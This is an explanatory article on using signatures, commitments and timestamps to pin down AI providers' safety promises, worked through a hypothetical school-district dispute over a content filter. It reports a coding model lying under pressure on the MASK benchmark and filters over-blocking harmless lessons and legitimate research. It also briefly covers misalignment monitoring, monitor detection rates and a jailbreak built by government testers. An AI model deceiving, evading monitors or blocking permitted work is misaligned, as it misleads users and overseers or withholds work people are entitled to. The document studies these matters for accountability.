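# Signed and Timestamped AI Safety Terms: What They Can Prove About Promised Safeguards

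## Safety promises by AI providers and the cryptographic tools for recording them

Signed AI safety terms are written statements of the safeguards that an AI provider, the company running an AI service, promises to its customers or the public. The provider signs the statement digitally. It may also have a third party certify the time, and enter the statement in a public log that outsiders can check. In a later dispute, the provider cannot credibly deny having made the promise or claim that it promised something weaker. Cryptographers have had the basic tools since the 1970s, and software companies routinely use them to sign updates. Safety promises are a harder case because the signature covers only a description of the service, whereas a customer who installs a signed update has the signed software itself. The service runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can change it without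 changing the promise.

### A dispute over a content filter

Suppose a school district buys an AI tutor under terms that the provider signed on 1 March. The terms include a content filter that scores each of the tutor's replies for harmful content from 0 to 1 and blocks any reply scoring 0.80 or more. The provider also promises 30 days' notice of changes. On 20 April a harmful reply reaches a student, and the district suspects that the provider raised the threshold to 0.95 on 10 April without telling anyone. That would let through a reply scoring 0.90, which the filter would have blocked in March. The provider would have owed the district notice of the change by 11 March.

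The district has only its copy of the terms and a transcript of the conversation, while the provider has the model, the filter settings, the scores and the server logs. If the provider put the threshold back to 0.80 on 21 April, the district could test the tutor throughout May and find that the filter works as promised. The district could ask for the April logs, but the provider wrote them and can edit them.

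This can happen without bad faith. An engineer may have loosened the filter because it kept blocking harmless history lessons about war, and may never have heard of the notice clause. The district has the same difficulty either way, because the party whose conduct is in question holds all the evidence about what happened.

### Where providers make safety promises

AI providers make safety promises in contracts, usage policies, system cards and published safety frameworks, which differ considerably in how binding they are.

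Contracts are the firmest promises, but most are private, and outsiders usually learn what they contain through announcements. In one such announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells business customers that a new system for detecting misuse will store data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get "zero data retention" on the models Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The storage arrangement is relevant to the district's problem because the provider would no longer have sole custody of some of the records.

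A usage policy is mostly a list of rules for customers, so the provider's own promises tend to appear in the notices around it. On 8 December 2026 Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude to develop new methods of breaking widely used cryptography. In the same notice, *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, it said matching safeguards were live on three named models and warned that they may block some legitimate research. Only this description of the safeguards is a statement about what Anthropic itself does, since the prohibition binds customers.

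System cards are technical reports that developers publish with a model, describing its capabilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes a change log and a section on safeguards. A school would first look for a section like the one on users under 18 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two earlier models.

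Cards also show why a model's name is a poor guide to its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model in two configurations. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards and goes to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the current versions keep this arrangement. A promise about "the model" would therefore not specify which safeguards the customer gets. Descriptions of safeguards can also change. In the change log of the card for the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic noted that it had updated its description of one safeguard, which now triggers a fallback to a different model.

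Of the safety promises AI providers make, published safety frameworks cover the largest risks but are the least binding. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", and says the goals in the accompanying safety roadmap are "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade itself. Some passages are firmer. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic undertakes to keep protections at least as strong as a named earlier set, though it adds that the specifics may change. This commitment is much harder to check than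 a numerical threshold such as 0.80.

Anthropic put five versions of this policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Writing about the first, GovAI's analysts thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow, but they worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A reader needs the old text to judge whether a company has weakened a promise. Anthropic publishes earlier versions of the policy with the changes marked, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives roadmap goals that it has completed or "meaningfully" modified. One entry preserves a goal for testing Anthropic's own defences as worded on 19 February 2026, with a target date of 1 January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026. These records are useful and there is no reason to doubt them, but they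 are on Anthropic's own website, so a reader who saved no copy in February depends on the company or an outside archive for the February text.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash is a short fingerprint of data:

*h* = H(*m*)

Here *m* is the document and H is a public function that anyone can run. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a document of any length into 64 characters. Changing "0.80" to "0.95" in a forty-page contract produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two documents with the same fingerprint. If the district wrote down *h* on 1 March and the provider produces a copy of the terms in May, the district can hash the copy and compare the result with *h*. A match means the copy is identical to the March text.

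Hashes do have a weakness when the data are easy to guess. If the provider published the hash of the threshold alone, a stranger could hash 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and would find the match within 101 attempts. A commitment solves this by mixing in a random value. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write it as

*com* = Commit(*m*; *ρ*)

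where *m* is the hidden message, *ρ* is the randomness and *com* is the value that the committing party publishes. They require two properties. A commitment is *hiding* if *com* leaks nothing about *m*, and *binding* if it is computationally infeasible to open the same *com* to two different messages. A simple way to build one is to hash a long random string together with the message.

The provider may well want to keep its filter's threshold secret, because people who know it can try to word their requests so that the replies score just below it. On 1 March the provider publishes *com* and gives the district *m* = 0.80 and *ρ* in confidence. If they later have a dispute, the district gives both values to an arbitrator, who recomputes the commitment and compares it with the published one. The provider cannot find another random string that makes *com* open to 0.95.

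A provider can commit to a whole model in the same way. Luck and colleagues describe an insurance company that wants to keep its claims model secret while assuring customers that it still uses the one an auditor approved. The commitment fixes which model the company means, but the company could still run a different one, so it needs a further proof for each decision to show that the committed model produced it. Similarly, in the district's case, a commitment to 0.80 fixes the provider's stated number but does not control the number in the filter's settings.

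### Signatures and non-repudiation

Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash by itself identifies nobody. A digital signature ties the document to a key:

*σ* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), and Verify(*pk*, *m*, *σ*) = accept or reject

The signer creates a pair of keys, keeps the signing key *sk* private and publishes the verifying key *pk*. *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, explains that anyone with *pk* can check a signature, but only a holder of *sk* can produce a valid one. In the district's case, the provider signs the terms on 1 March and the district's lawyer checks the signature. If anyone alters the threshold in the text after the signing, the check fails.

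The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists three services that a properly implemented signature provides. In the glossary entry NIST's *digital signature* they are origin authentication, data integrity and signatory non-repudiation. Integrity means that the text has not changed, and origin authentication means that it came from the party it appears to come from. Non-repudiation is evidence strong enough that the party cannot credibly deny having made the statement. People easily confuse it with the other two, and an older kind of tag shows the difference:

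*t* = MAC(*k*, *m*)

This is a message authentication code, for which both sides share one secret key *k*. If the provider sends the terms with such a tag, the district can satisfy itself that they are unaltered and that the provider sent them, since only the two of them know *k* and the district knows that it did not write the tag. An arbitrator has no such assurance. The district also holds *k*, and could have typed "0.80" into the terms and computed a perfectly good tag. With a signature, the district never has the signing key, and the arbitrator can reason as follows:

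Verify(*pk* of the provider, *m*, *σ*) = accept ⇒ a holder of the provider's *sk* signed *m*

IEEE's overview *Non-repudiation* similarly identifies the distinguishing requirement as evidence that satisfies a third party who was not present and trusts neither side. NIST defines the service more modestly, as one that supports a third party's determination of whether an entity signed a message. "Supports" is accurate because the formula refers only to *a holder* of the key. A thief may have copied the key, or the published *pk* may never have belonged to the provider, so evidence about who controls the keys is needed to rule out these possibilities.

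The term "non-repudiation" also overstates what the mathematics can do. According to the glossary entry in Synac's *non repudiation service*, the service does not stop anyone from denying a message. It only supplies evidence to store and later show to whoever resolves the dispute. McCullagh and Caelli, in a passage from 2000 that appears under the Society of American Archivists' *nonrepudiation* entry, point out that in law an alleged signatory can always contest a signature. The signatory may argue that it was forged, or may admit that it is genuine but argue that somebody obtained it by fraud or undue influence, which no verification algorithm can help to assess.

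Sending and receiving need separate evidence too. The international standard *Information security — Non-repudiation* treats non-repudiation of origin and non-repudiation of delivery as different services. Suppose the provider produces a signed notice of the new threshold under the notice clause, dated 11 March. The signature establishes that the notice comes from the provider, but not that the provider wrote it in March or that it reached the district. A receipt signed by the district would establish delivery.

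A signature also does not make a statement true. The provider could sign the sentence "the threshold stood at 0.80 throughout April" even if the filter had run at 0.95, and the signature would still verify. Truth is hardly at issue in the March terms, because they promise future conduct, and the provider keeps or breaks that promise later. The signature gives the district a fixed text to compare with the provider's conduct, but the district still has to find out what that conduct was.

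All of this depends on nobody being able to forge signatures, and researchers have begun using AI to find weaknesses in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that researchers found in July 2026 using one of Anthropic's models. The attack significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, but it affected no production system. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any common signature scheme is affected.

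The two companies did say that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature* (Dang, Lichtinger and colleagues, 2024) specifies one of these, a signature scheme called ML-DSA, and a provider signing safety terms now has good reason to choose it. A broken scheme would hurt the district more than the provider, because once strangers can forge signatures, the provider can plausibly claim that a genuine one was forged.

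### Four questions about a safety promise

The district's complaint raises four questions, and answering one does not settle the next. The provider may admit that it issued the March terms but argue that newer terms replaced them. It may accept that the March terms applied but insist that the filter ran at 0.80. Even if the filter did run at 0.80, it may have let the harmful reply through because it scored the reply at 0.60. The provider would then have kept its promise even though the safeguard failed.

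Even very strong cryptography does not close that last gap. Luck and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider who knows the audit data in advance can obtain a valid certificate that a model is over 99% accurate on those data, even though it scores below 30% on new examples of the same kind. The proof in their attack is sound, but it covers only the audit data, while the customer cares about how the model performs on new data.

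| Question | In the district's dispute | Evidence that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Who promised what? | Did the provider promise to block replies scoring 0.80 or more? | A digital signature on precisely worded terms |
| When did the provider make the promise, and was it still in force? | Did the 1 March terms still apply on 20 April? | Timestamps from a third party, and public append-only logs of every version |
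| What ran on a given request? | Which threshold did the filter apply to the reply of 20 April? | Checks on the model's identity, signed receipts for single requests, hardware attestation (a chip's signed statement of the code loaded), and zero-knowledge proofs (which verify a computation without revealing its hidden inputs) |
| Did the safeguard work? | Does the filter give harmful replies high enough scores to block them? | Tests and audits on fresh examples, and investigation of incidents |

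## What signed safety terms must say before they can be checked

Suppose the March terms had contained the sentence "we apply industry-leading safeguards" instead of the 0.80 threshold. The district could verify the signature and prove to any arbitrator that the provider wrote those words, but it would gain very little, because a signature preserves the wording without making it more precise. A filter set at 0.95 is compatible with the sentence, and so is a filter that misses half of all harmful replies, as long as competitors' filters miss more.

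Some published wording is even looser. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that its risk assessment process "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle, so it could skip the assessment at any given stage without contradicting that sentence. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by examining which actions the wording of OpenAI's main safety framework requires and which it only encourages or allows.

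### Eight commitments, 30 indicators

When safety commitments are vague, readers have to work out for themselves what would count as meeting them. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting publicly on safety. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to score all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and found that the commitments contained no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough.

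They therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and searched for documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

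These scores measure published evidence, which is only a rough guide to conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it scored zero on that commitment. Other points were too easy to earn. Many companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

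The two scorers' agreement rate, 75.6%, is probably the most useful figure for anyone drafting safety terms. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores before discussing them with their colleagues, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core reason. Signatures on the 2023 text would not have resolved any of those disagreements. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its specific goal and the evidence that would be enough to show completion.

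### OpenAI's "ambiguous" requirement

More detailed documents can fail in the same way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm, includes a table of capability levels and the safeguards each one requires. For "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with "High" cybersecurity capability, it requires protection against misalignment, meaning the model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

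In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the first launch to get that label, because it could not rule out that level of capability. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring would not be an adequate safeguard for internal deployment, since it ran after the event and could not prevent harm.

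OpenAI said in a note in the same card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the table column that describes the risk, but the safeguards column contains no such condition.

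Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, based on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the text unambiguous. They have the stronger case. An early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, so the critics' reading predates the dispute. OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the risk column can be read as the reason for the safeguards, and that reason is weaker if the model lacks autonomy. But OpenAI also wrote in the card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so even on its own reading, nobody could say with much confidence whether the requirement applied.

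A signature would not have helped either side, because both relied on the same text and nobody questioned that it was genuine. A better draft would have put the condition in the safeguards column and named the test for autonomy. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions, and by August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

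### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, which makes the Grok models, did commit itself to a number. In its risk management framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a criterion for deployment that a model's dishonesty rate be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs when under pressure to lie. Six days later the company published xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reports a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model.

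xAI's defence in the card was that it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did not raise "serious concerns". Gallagher summarises this as a claim that the threshold did not apply. That is a fair description of the effect, but xAI did not actually mention the threshold in the card. Nor did its framework contain an exception for coding models. It did contain a clause under which the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark, and xAI could have invoked that clause but did not. The defence is also weak on its own terms, because xAI wrote in the same card that the model could be used for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running the tests.

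xAI kept the limit in its framework of December 2025. It is missing from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, in which xAI (2026) undertakes to release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", using an overall judgment of the evidence. No single test result could show that xAI had broken this promise. Critics could catch the company out in 2025 only because it had published a number, which gives other companies a reason to avoid publishing one.

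The numerical limit was also less exact than it looked. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for another xAI model, lists a dishonesty rate of 0.47 with reasoning, which meets the limit, and 0.63 without it, which does not. By April 2026 xAI was testing with "a modified version" of the MASK questions, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). In August it corrected a MASK result five days after the date on its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). A term that relies on a benchmark should therefore name the benchmark's version, the model's settings and the published result that counts.

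A limit can be easy to check and still be the wrong one. The review *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment, which the limit was supposed to address.

### The district's terms as a record

The district's terms could fit into a short record like this one, with invented names and shortened hashes:

```
Terms:            school-tutor, version 1
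In force:         1 March 00:00 UTC to 30 June 23:59 UTC
Covers:           web app, tablet app and API,
                  including any fallback model
Model snapshot:   tutor-0214
System prompt:    SHA-256 of prompt.txt = 4be1...90c7
Filter:           reply-filter 3.2
Filter settings:  commitment to filter.json = a83f...12de
Rule:             block every reply scoring 0.80 or more
Exceptions:       none
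Notice:           30 days, in writing, to the district's lawyer,
                  before any change to the lines above
Emergencies:      provider may lower the threshold or suspend
                  the tutor at once; notice within 24 hours
Records:          for each reply: time, route, snapshot, filter
                  version, settings, score, action;
                  keep for 12 months
Inspection:       auditor named by both sides, within
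                  10 working days of a request
```

Each line could turn out to be false. An arbitrator who found that the filter let through a reply scoring 0.90 on 20 April would not need to decide what "industry-leading" means.

The "Covers" line is there because a product name may refer to several systems. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors send high-risk GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. If the district's terms covered only the main model, they might not apply to replies from the fallback. Gallagher describes a related dispute over Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's Gemini 3 model. In February 2026 an updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied.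 The spokesperson later added that Google had also run further ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because Google had not named the snapshot Deep Think used, Gallagher could only infer that it had been running on the new model all along.

A promise can also apply to nothing currently in use. In a February 2025 draft framework, xAI said it expected the policy to apply to future models "not currently in development". The district's record avoids this problem by naming an existing snapshot. Whether the provider ran its published safety tests on that snapshot is a separate question.

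The system prompt contains the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. For Grok Code Fast 1, xAI inserts a fixed safety prompt and appends any instructions the customer has written. A hash of the combined text would differ for every customer, so it makes more sense to hash only the provider's part. The terms should then state who may add instructions and which ones take priority if they conflict.

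Even trivial changes to a file also change its hash. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, recorded a new hash for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework in July 2026, when the only change was that a reference to one OpenAI article had replaced a reference to another. If the provider's filter.json contained a "last opened" date, the hash would change every day and the district would soon start ignoring the notices. The file should contain every setting that affects the filter's behaviour and nothing else.

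A threshold means little unless the terms also name the version of the filter that produces the scores. Otherwise, the provider could retrain the filter so that a reply that used to score 0.90 now scores 0.70, and it would still be following the rule "block at 0.80" while protecting students less. The record therefore names reply-filter 3.2.

Alternatively, the provider could promise a result, such as a minimum detection rate. OpenAI set the threshold for its cybersecurity classifier so that the classifier caught at least 90% of cybersecurity content in testing. A promise like that still applies after the classifier is retrained, but the two sides have to agree on the test examples and on who labels them. It also puts the failure rate in writing. A second OpenAI monitor caught 77.8% of the risky user prompts in a deliberately difficult test, and only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky.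 With figures like these, a provider can honestly promise a detection rate, but not that the filter stops all harmful content.

The last two lines of the record are about evidence. If the provider deleted its logs after 14 days, the entry for 20 April would disappear on 4 May, possibly before the district had asked for it. The record requires the provider to keep scores and settings for 12 months, but not to keep the students' conversations that long. The inspection line gives a named person the right to see the records, with a deadline. But under xAI's 2025 framework, the company "may" show unredacted documents to vetted outside testers or government agencies, which leaves the decision with xAI and does not include customers among the possible recipients.

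### Clauses on changes and emergencies

Every provider will want to be able to change its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that all 12 published policies provide for updates. But a change clause can be so broad that it cancels the promise. xAI reserves the right to change its approach "in order to make additional improvements". Almost any change can be called an improvement, including raising the filter's threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 to let through history lessons it had been blocking.

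The notice line in the district's record is narrower and specifies what counts as a change, how far ahead the provider must announce it, in what form, and to whom. The provider therefore could not argue in May that a mention in a product blog had been sufficient. Contract law and consumer law determine how much force such clauses have in court.

Thirty days is too long to wait when a safeguard is failing. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to develop a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around the safeguards. OpenAI also reported that it had updated the settings of its main cyber monitor several times while outside testers were working on it. A provider that finds a similar weakness in the tutor's filter should be able to fix it the same day.

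Under the district's emergency clause, the provider may lower the threshold, which blocks more, and tell the district within 24 hours. It may not raise the threshold without notice, even if it gets many complaints about blocked lessons, unless the district agrees to amend the terms.

Such a rule is harder to write for other kinds of change. A new model snapshot or filter version may be stricter on violence but more lenient on self-harm, so it can't simply be called "stricter". Under the record, the provider therefore may not replace the model or the filter in an emergency, but may suspend the tutor during the notice period. A hospital that depended on an AI service might find suspension worse than an untested filter, and would want a different clause.

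### Secrecy, flexibility and hidden settings

Providers can reasonably resist terms this exact. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, partly because the full version contained information attackers could use. xAI reserves the right to redact its publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of how to assess these risks is still developing. That argument is stronger for a policy on future models than for a filter that is already running, because the provider knows the filter's settings exactly.

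A commitment removes much of the secrecy problem. The provider signs and publishes the commitment value a83f...12de and keeps filter.json private. It gives the file and the random value only to the auditor, who opens the commitment and confirms that the file contains the 0.80 threshold. The published copy of the terms can then leave out the "Rule" line.

The commitment works only if the auditor reads the file at the start. Otherwise the provider could commit to a threshold of 0.95 in March, or to an empty file, and still comply. The auditor should also keep a copy, or the terms should state what happens if the provider refuses to open the commitment in a dispute. Without one of these, the provider could avoid an awkward comparison by claiming to have lost the random value needed to open the commitment.

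Commitments do less to preserve a provider's flexibility. A provider that adjusts its filter every week would have to sign a new commitment every week, and under the district's terms it would still owe notice of each change. A customer that trusted its provider more might let it change hidden settings at any time, as long as it published a new commitment the same day. Outsiders would then know that the settings had changed, and when, without learning what they were.

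In the district's case, the provider could no longer argue that its terms allowed 0.95, or that classifying the change as an "improvement" excused it from giving notice. An auditor could ask for the settings file in use on 20 April and compare it with the commitment from March. But the provider would supply that file, and it could hand over the March file instead.

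## Proving who signed the terms and when

The provider could end the dispute without handing over a false settings file, by denying that it signed the March terms or by producing different terms with the same date.

### Checking the March signature

Suppose the district's lawyer has four files from March: the terms, the provider's signature on them, a certificate and a timestamp token. The lawyer's software first hashes the terms. It needs the original file, because opening the contract in a word processor and saving it again could make genuine terms fail the check. The software then runs the Verify function with the provider's public key.

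The third step ties the key to the company. A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority, a firm that checks who applicants are before it vouches for their keys:

*cert* = Sign(*sk* of the authority, (legal name, *pk*, start date, end date, permitted uses))

The authority's key usually comes with a certificate from a higher authority, and the software follows this chain up to a root key it already trusts. The lawyer still has to read the name on the certificate, because the software will accept a valid certificate that belongs to the wrong company. Many website certificates show only that the applicant controlled a domain name. For a contract, the certificate should contain the legal name of the company that owes the district the filter, which may differ by one word from the name of a subsidiary.

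Finally, the key must have been valid when the provider used it. Certificates expire, and an authority can revoke one early, for instance after a theft. If *t* is the time of signing, the lawyer needs

start date ≤ *t* ≤ end date, and *t* < time of revocation

The signer's own clock normally supplies *t*, so someone who steals the key in May can write "1 March" into a new signature, and it will verify. The timestamp token instead supplies a time from a third party. *RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), the internet standard for such tokens, gives the example of a token showing that a signature existed before the revocation, which lets people keep relying on the signature afterwards.

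The provider should timestamp the signature itself. A timestamp token for the text alone would show that the terms existed by 1 March, but the provider could have signed them as late as May.

### What the provider can still deny

These checks show only that someone used the key, so they can all succeed on terms that nobody in charge at the provider ever saw. McCullagh and Caelli (2000) criticized the technical meaning of "non-repudiation" for this reason in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*. An independent witness can watch a person sign on paper, whereas a certificate authority vouches for the key beforehand and takes no part in the signing.

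Some engineers had tried to settle who signed by including in the certificate a single "non-repudiation" bit that the certificate authority can switch on. McCullagh and Caelli doubted that one bit could do this. *The myth of non-repudiation* (2012), an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, similarly criticizes the ambitions of engineers and of marketing staff at e-signature vendors. The critics are right, because a bit set before the terms exist cannot be evidence of who later signed them. Later editions of the certificate standard renamed the bit "content commitment".

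McCullagh and Caelli also objected to rules that would make the alleged signer prove a forgery. Under common law, the party relying on a signature has to prove it is genuine. They thought the owner of an ordinary, virus-prone computer could hardly ever prove that a signature was forged. This worry applies less to an AI provider, which can protect a key and investigate its theft far better than a school district can.

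The most obvious way for a provider to deny its signature is to claim that someone stole the key. McCullagh and Caelli described how a virus could search a computer for the key file and send it over the internet. The provider can prevent this by generating the key inside a hardware security module, a device that signs documents on request and is built so that nobody can copy the key out of it. An intruder could still send the device a document to sign, so the provider should require two people to approve each signature and keep the device's log. Even then, malware could show the approvers terms with a threshold of 0.95 while sending the device terms with 0.80. McCullagh and Caelli wanted an independently evaluated computer system for the whole act of signing, partly to rule out such swaps. Few companies go that far for a contract, but the approvers can at least compare the hash on a second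 machine.

An employee may also have signed without authority, such as a sales manager eager to close a deal. If the certificate is in the manager's name, the provider can accept that the signature is genuine but argue that the manager had no power to bind the company. An organisational seal avoids much of this argument. It is a signature made with a key whose certificate is in the company's name, and EU law presumes that seals meeting its strictest requirements are genuine. To disown sealed terms, the provider would have to say that its own controls had failed. But a seal doesn't identify the person who approved the document, so the provider needs a separate record of that.

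The provider might instead claim that the authority issued the certificate to an impostor. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's domains. The district can prepare for this claim by including a hash of the provider's public key in the paper contract, so that it doesn't depend on the authority alone. Other documents signed with the same key also help, because a provider that has collected payment on invoices sealed with that key will struggle to attribute it to an impostor.

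The hardest claim to answer is that the key was stolen before the signing. Suppose the provider has the certificate revoked on 2 May and says that a thief had been using the key since 25 February. Revocation lists have a field for this earlier date. The timestamp token of 1 March shows that the signature existed two months before the revocation, but according to the provider, the thief made it.

A timestamp cannot refute the provider's claim that someone copied its key and forged the terms. The district would have to argue that the hardware module makes copying the key unlikely, and that the provider ran the tutor and took the district's money for nine weeks under the terms it now calls forged. A better defence is a clause that makes the provider responsible for every signature made with its key until it reports a compromise. The clause could also require the provider to confirm the terms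 with its new key within, say, five days of a revocation. If the provider refused, the district would learn about the problem in May rather than during a lawsuit.

### Timestamps from an authority, a chain or a blockchain

Under RFC 3161, the provider sends a timestamping authority the hash of its signature and the name of the hash function. It can add a nonce, a large random number that the authority has to repeat in its reply, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one. The reply contains a token along these lines:

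```
Hash function:    SHA-256
Hash:             7c02...e5b9
Time:             1 March 10:15:32 UTC
Accuracy:         1 second
Serial number:    48211907
Policy:           identifier of the authority's published rules
Signature:        made with the authority's timestamping key
```

The authority never receives the terms. It takes the time from its own clock, gives each token a unique serial number and signs the token with a key it uses for nothing else. The lawyer checks that the hash in the token matches the provider's signature, then checks the authority's signature and certificate the same way as the provider's.

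The timestamp's reliability depends on the authority's clock and honesty. An authority that wanted to help the provider could put any date in the token. The standard requires a trustworthy source of time, but Adams and colleagues set no overall security requirements for running the service and left customers to decide whether an authority's policies were good enough. Getting tokens from two unrelated authorities is an easy precaution.

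A token sets only the latest date a document could have been created, and the document could be much older. This is still useful against backdating. Suppose the provider presents a notice of the new threshold dated 11 March, but the notice's earliest token is from 2 May. The provider may have forgotten to timestamp the notice in March, but it has no outside evidence that the notice existed before the incident.

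Haber and Stornetta, in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, set out in 1991 to make false dates infeasible even if the timestamping service colludes with the customer. One of their solutions links all the documents the service receives into a chain. In simplified form, the link for document number *n* is

*L*ₙ = H(*L*ₙ₋₁, *h*ₙ, *t*ₙ)

where *h*ₙ is the document's hash, *t*ₙ the time and *L*ₙ₋₁ the previous link. The customer gets back the link and enough of its neighbours to show where the document sits in the chain. If the service tried in May to insert a notice dated 11 March, every later link would change and would no longer match the links that other customers already hold.

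The company Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and prints its current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020). To backdate a document past a printed hash, Surety would have to replace the newspaper in libraries. However, the verifier has to check the document's place in the chain as well as its stated time. The conference paper *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* describes an attack in which colluding parties defeat Haber and Stornetta's scheme because the verifier checks only the stated time.

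Later schemes save space with a hash tree. The service hashes the documents from one period in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single root hash remains, which is all it publishes. A customer can prove that a document is under that root with one hash per level, so about 20 hashes are enough for a million documents. Customers must still trust the service about the order of documents within the same period.

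Blockchain anchoring applies the same idea to a public chain that no single company runs. Someone puts the root hash into a Bitcoin transaction, and the customer keeps the path of hashes that leads from the signature to the transaction and on to a block. Changing the date would mean redoing the computing work behind that block and all later ones, so the customer must trust that no single party controls most of the network's computing power. The times are approximate because Bitcoin's rules allow block times to be wrong by up to about two hours. That is accurate enough for a 30-day notice period but could cause arguments under an emergency clause with a 24-hour limit.

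### Two sets of terms with the same date

Even a reliable timestamp shows only that the terms existed by that date. It does not show that the provider published them, that they were in force, or that they were the only version.

Suppose the provider writes two versions on 1 March. Version A blocks replies scoring 0.80 or more, and version B blocks only those scoring 0.95 or more. The provider signs both and obtains a token for each. It gives version A to the district and tells the public only that its safety terms are "signed and timestamped". In May, after the incident, a journalist asks to see the terms, and the provider produces version B. The journalist checks the hash, the signature, the certificate and the token, and all four checks pass.

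The timestamping authority cannot expose a customer who timestamps two versions of the terms. RFC 3161 forbids it to examine the submitted hash beyond checking its length, or to identify the requester in the token. These rules keep customers' documents private, but they also leave nothing in the two tokens to show that they came from the same customer. A chain of hashes or a blockchain would not help either, since it would contain both versions with correct dates.

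Preparing more versions takes almost no effort. The provider could sign sixteen, one for each threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, and later pick whichever suited it best. Dishonest tipsters do much the same when they send each group a different prediction and then contact only the group that received the right one.

The district is better placed than the journalist because it holds a signed copy of version A. If version B is found, the provider has to explain why it signed contradictory promises on the same morning. It would probably say that B replaced A, and a later token on B would support this. But if each token is accurate to one second, Adams and colleagues' rule requires a gap of more than two seconds to establish the order, so nobody could tell which came first from tokens only a second apart.

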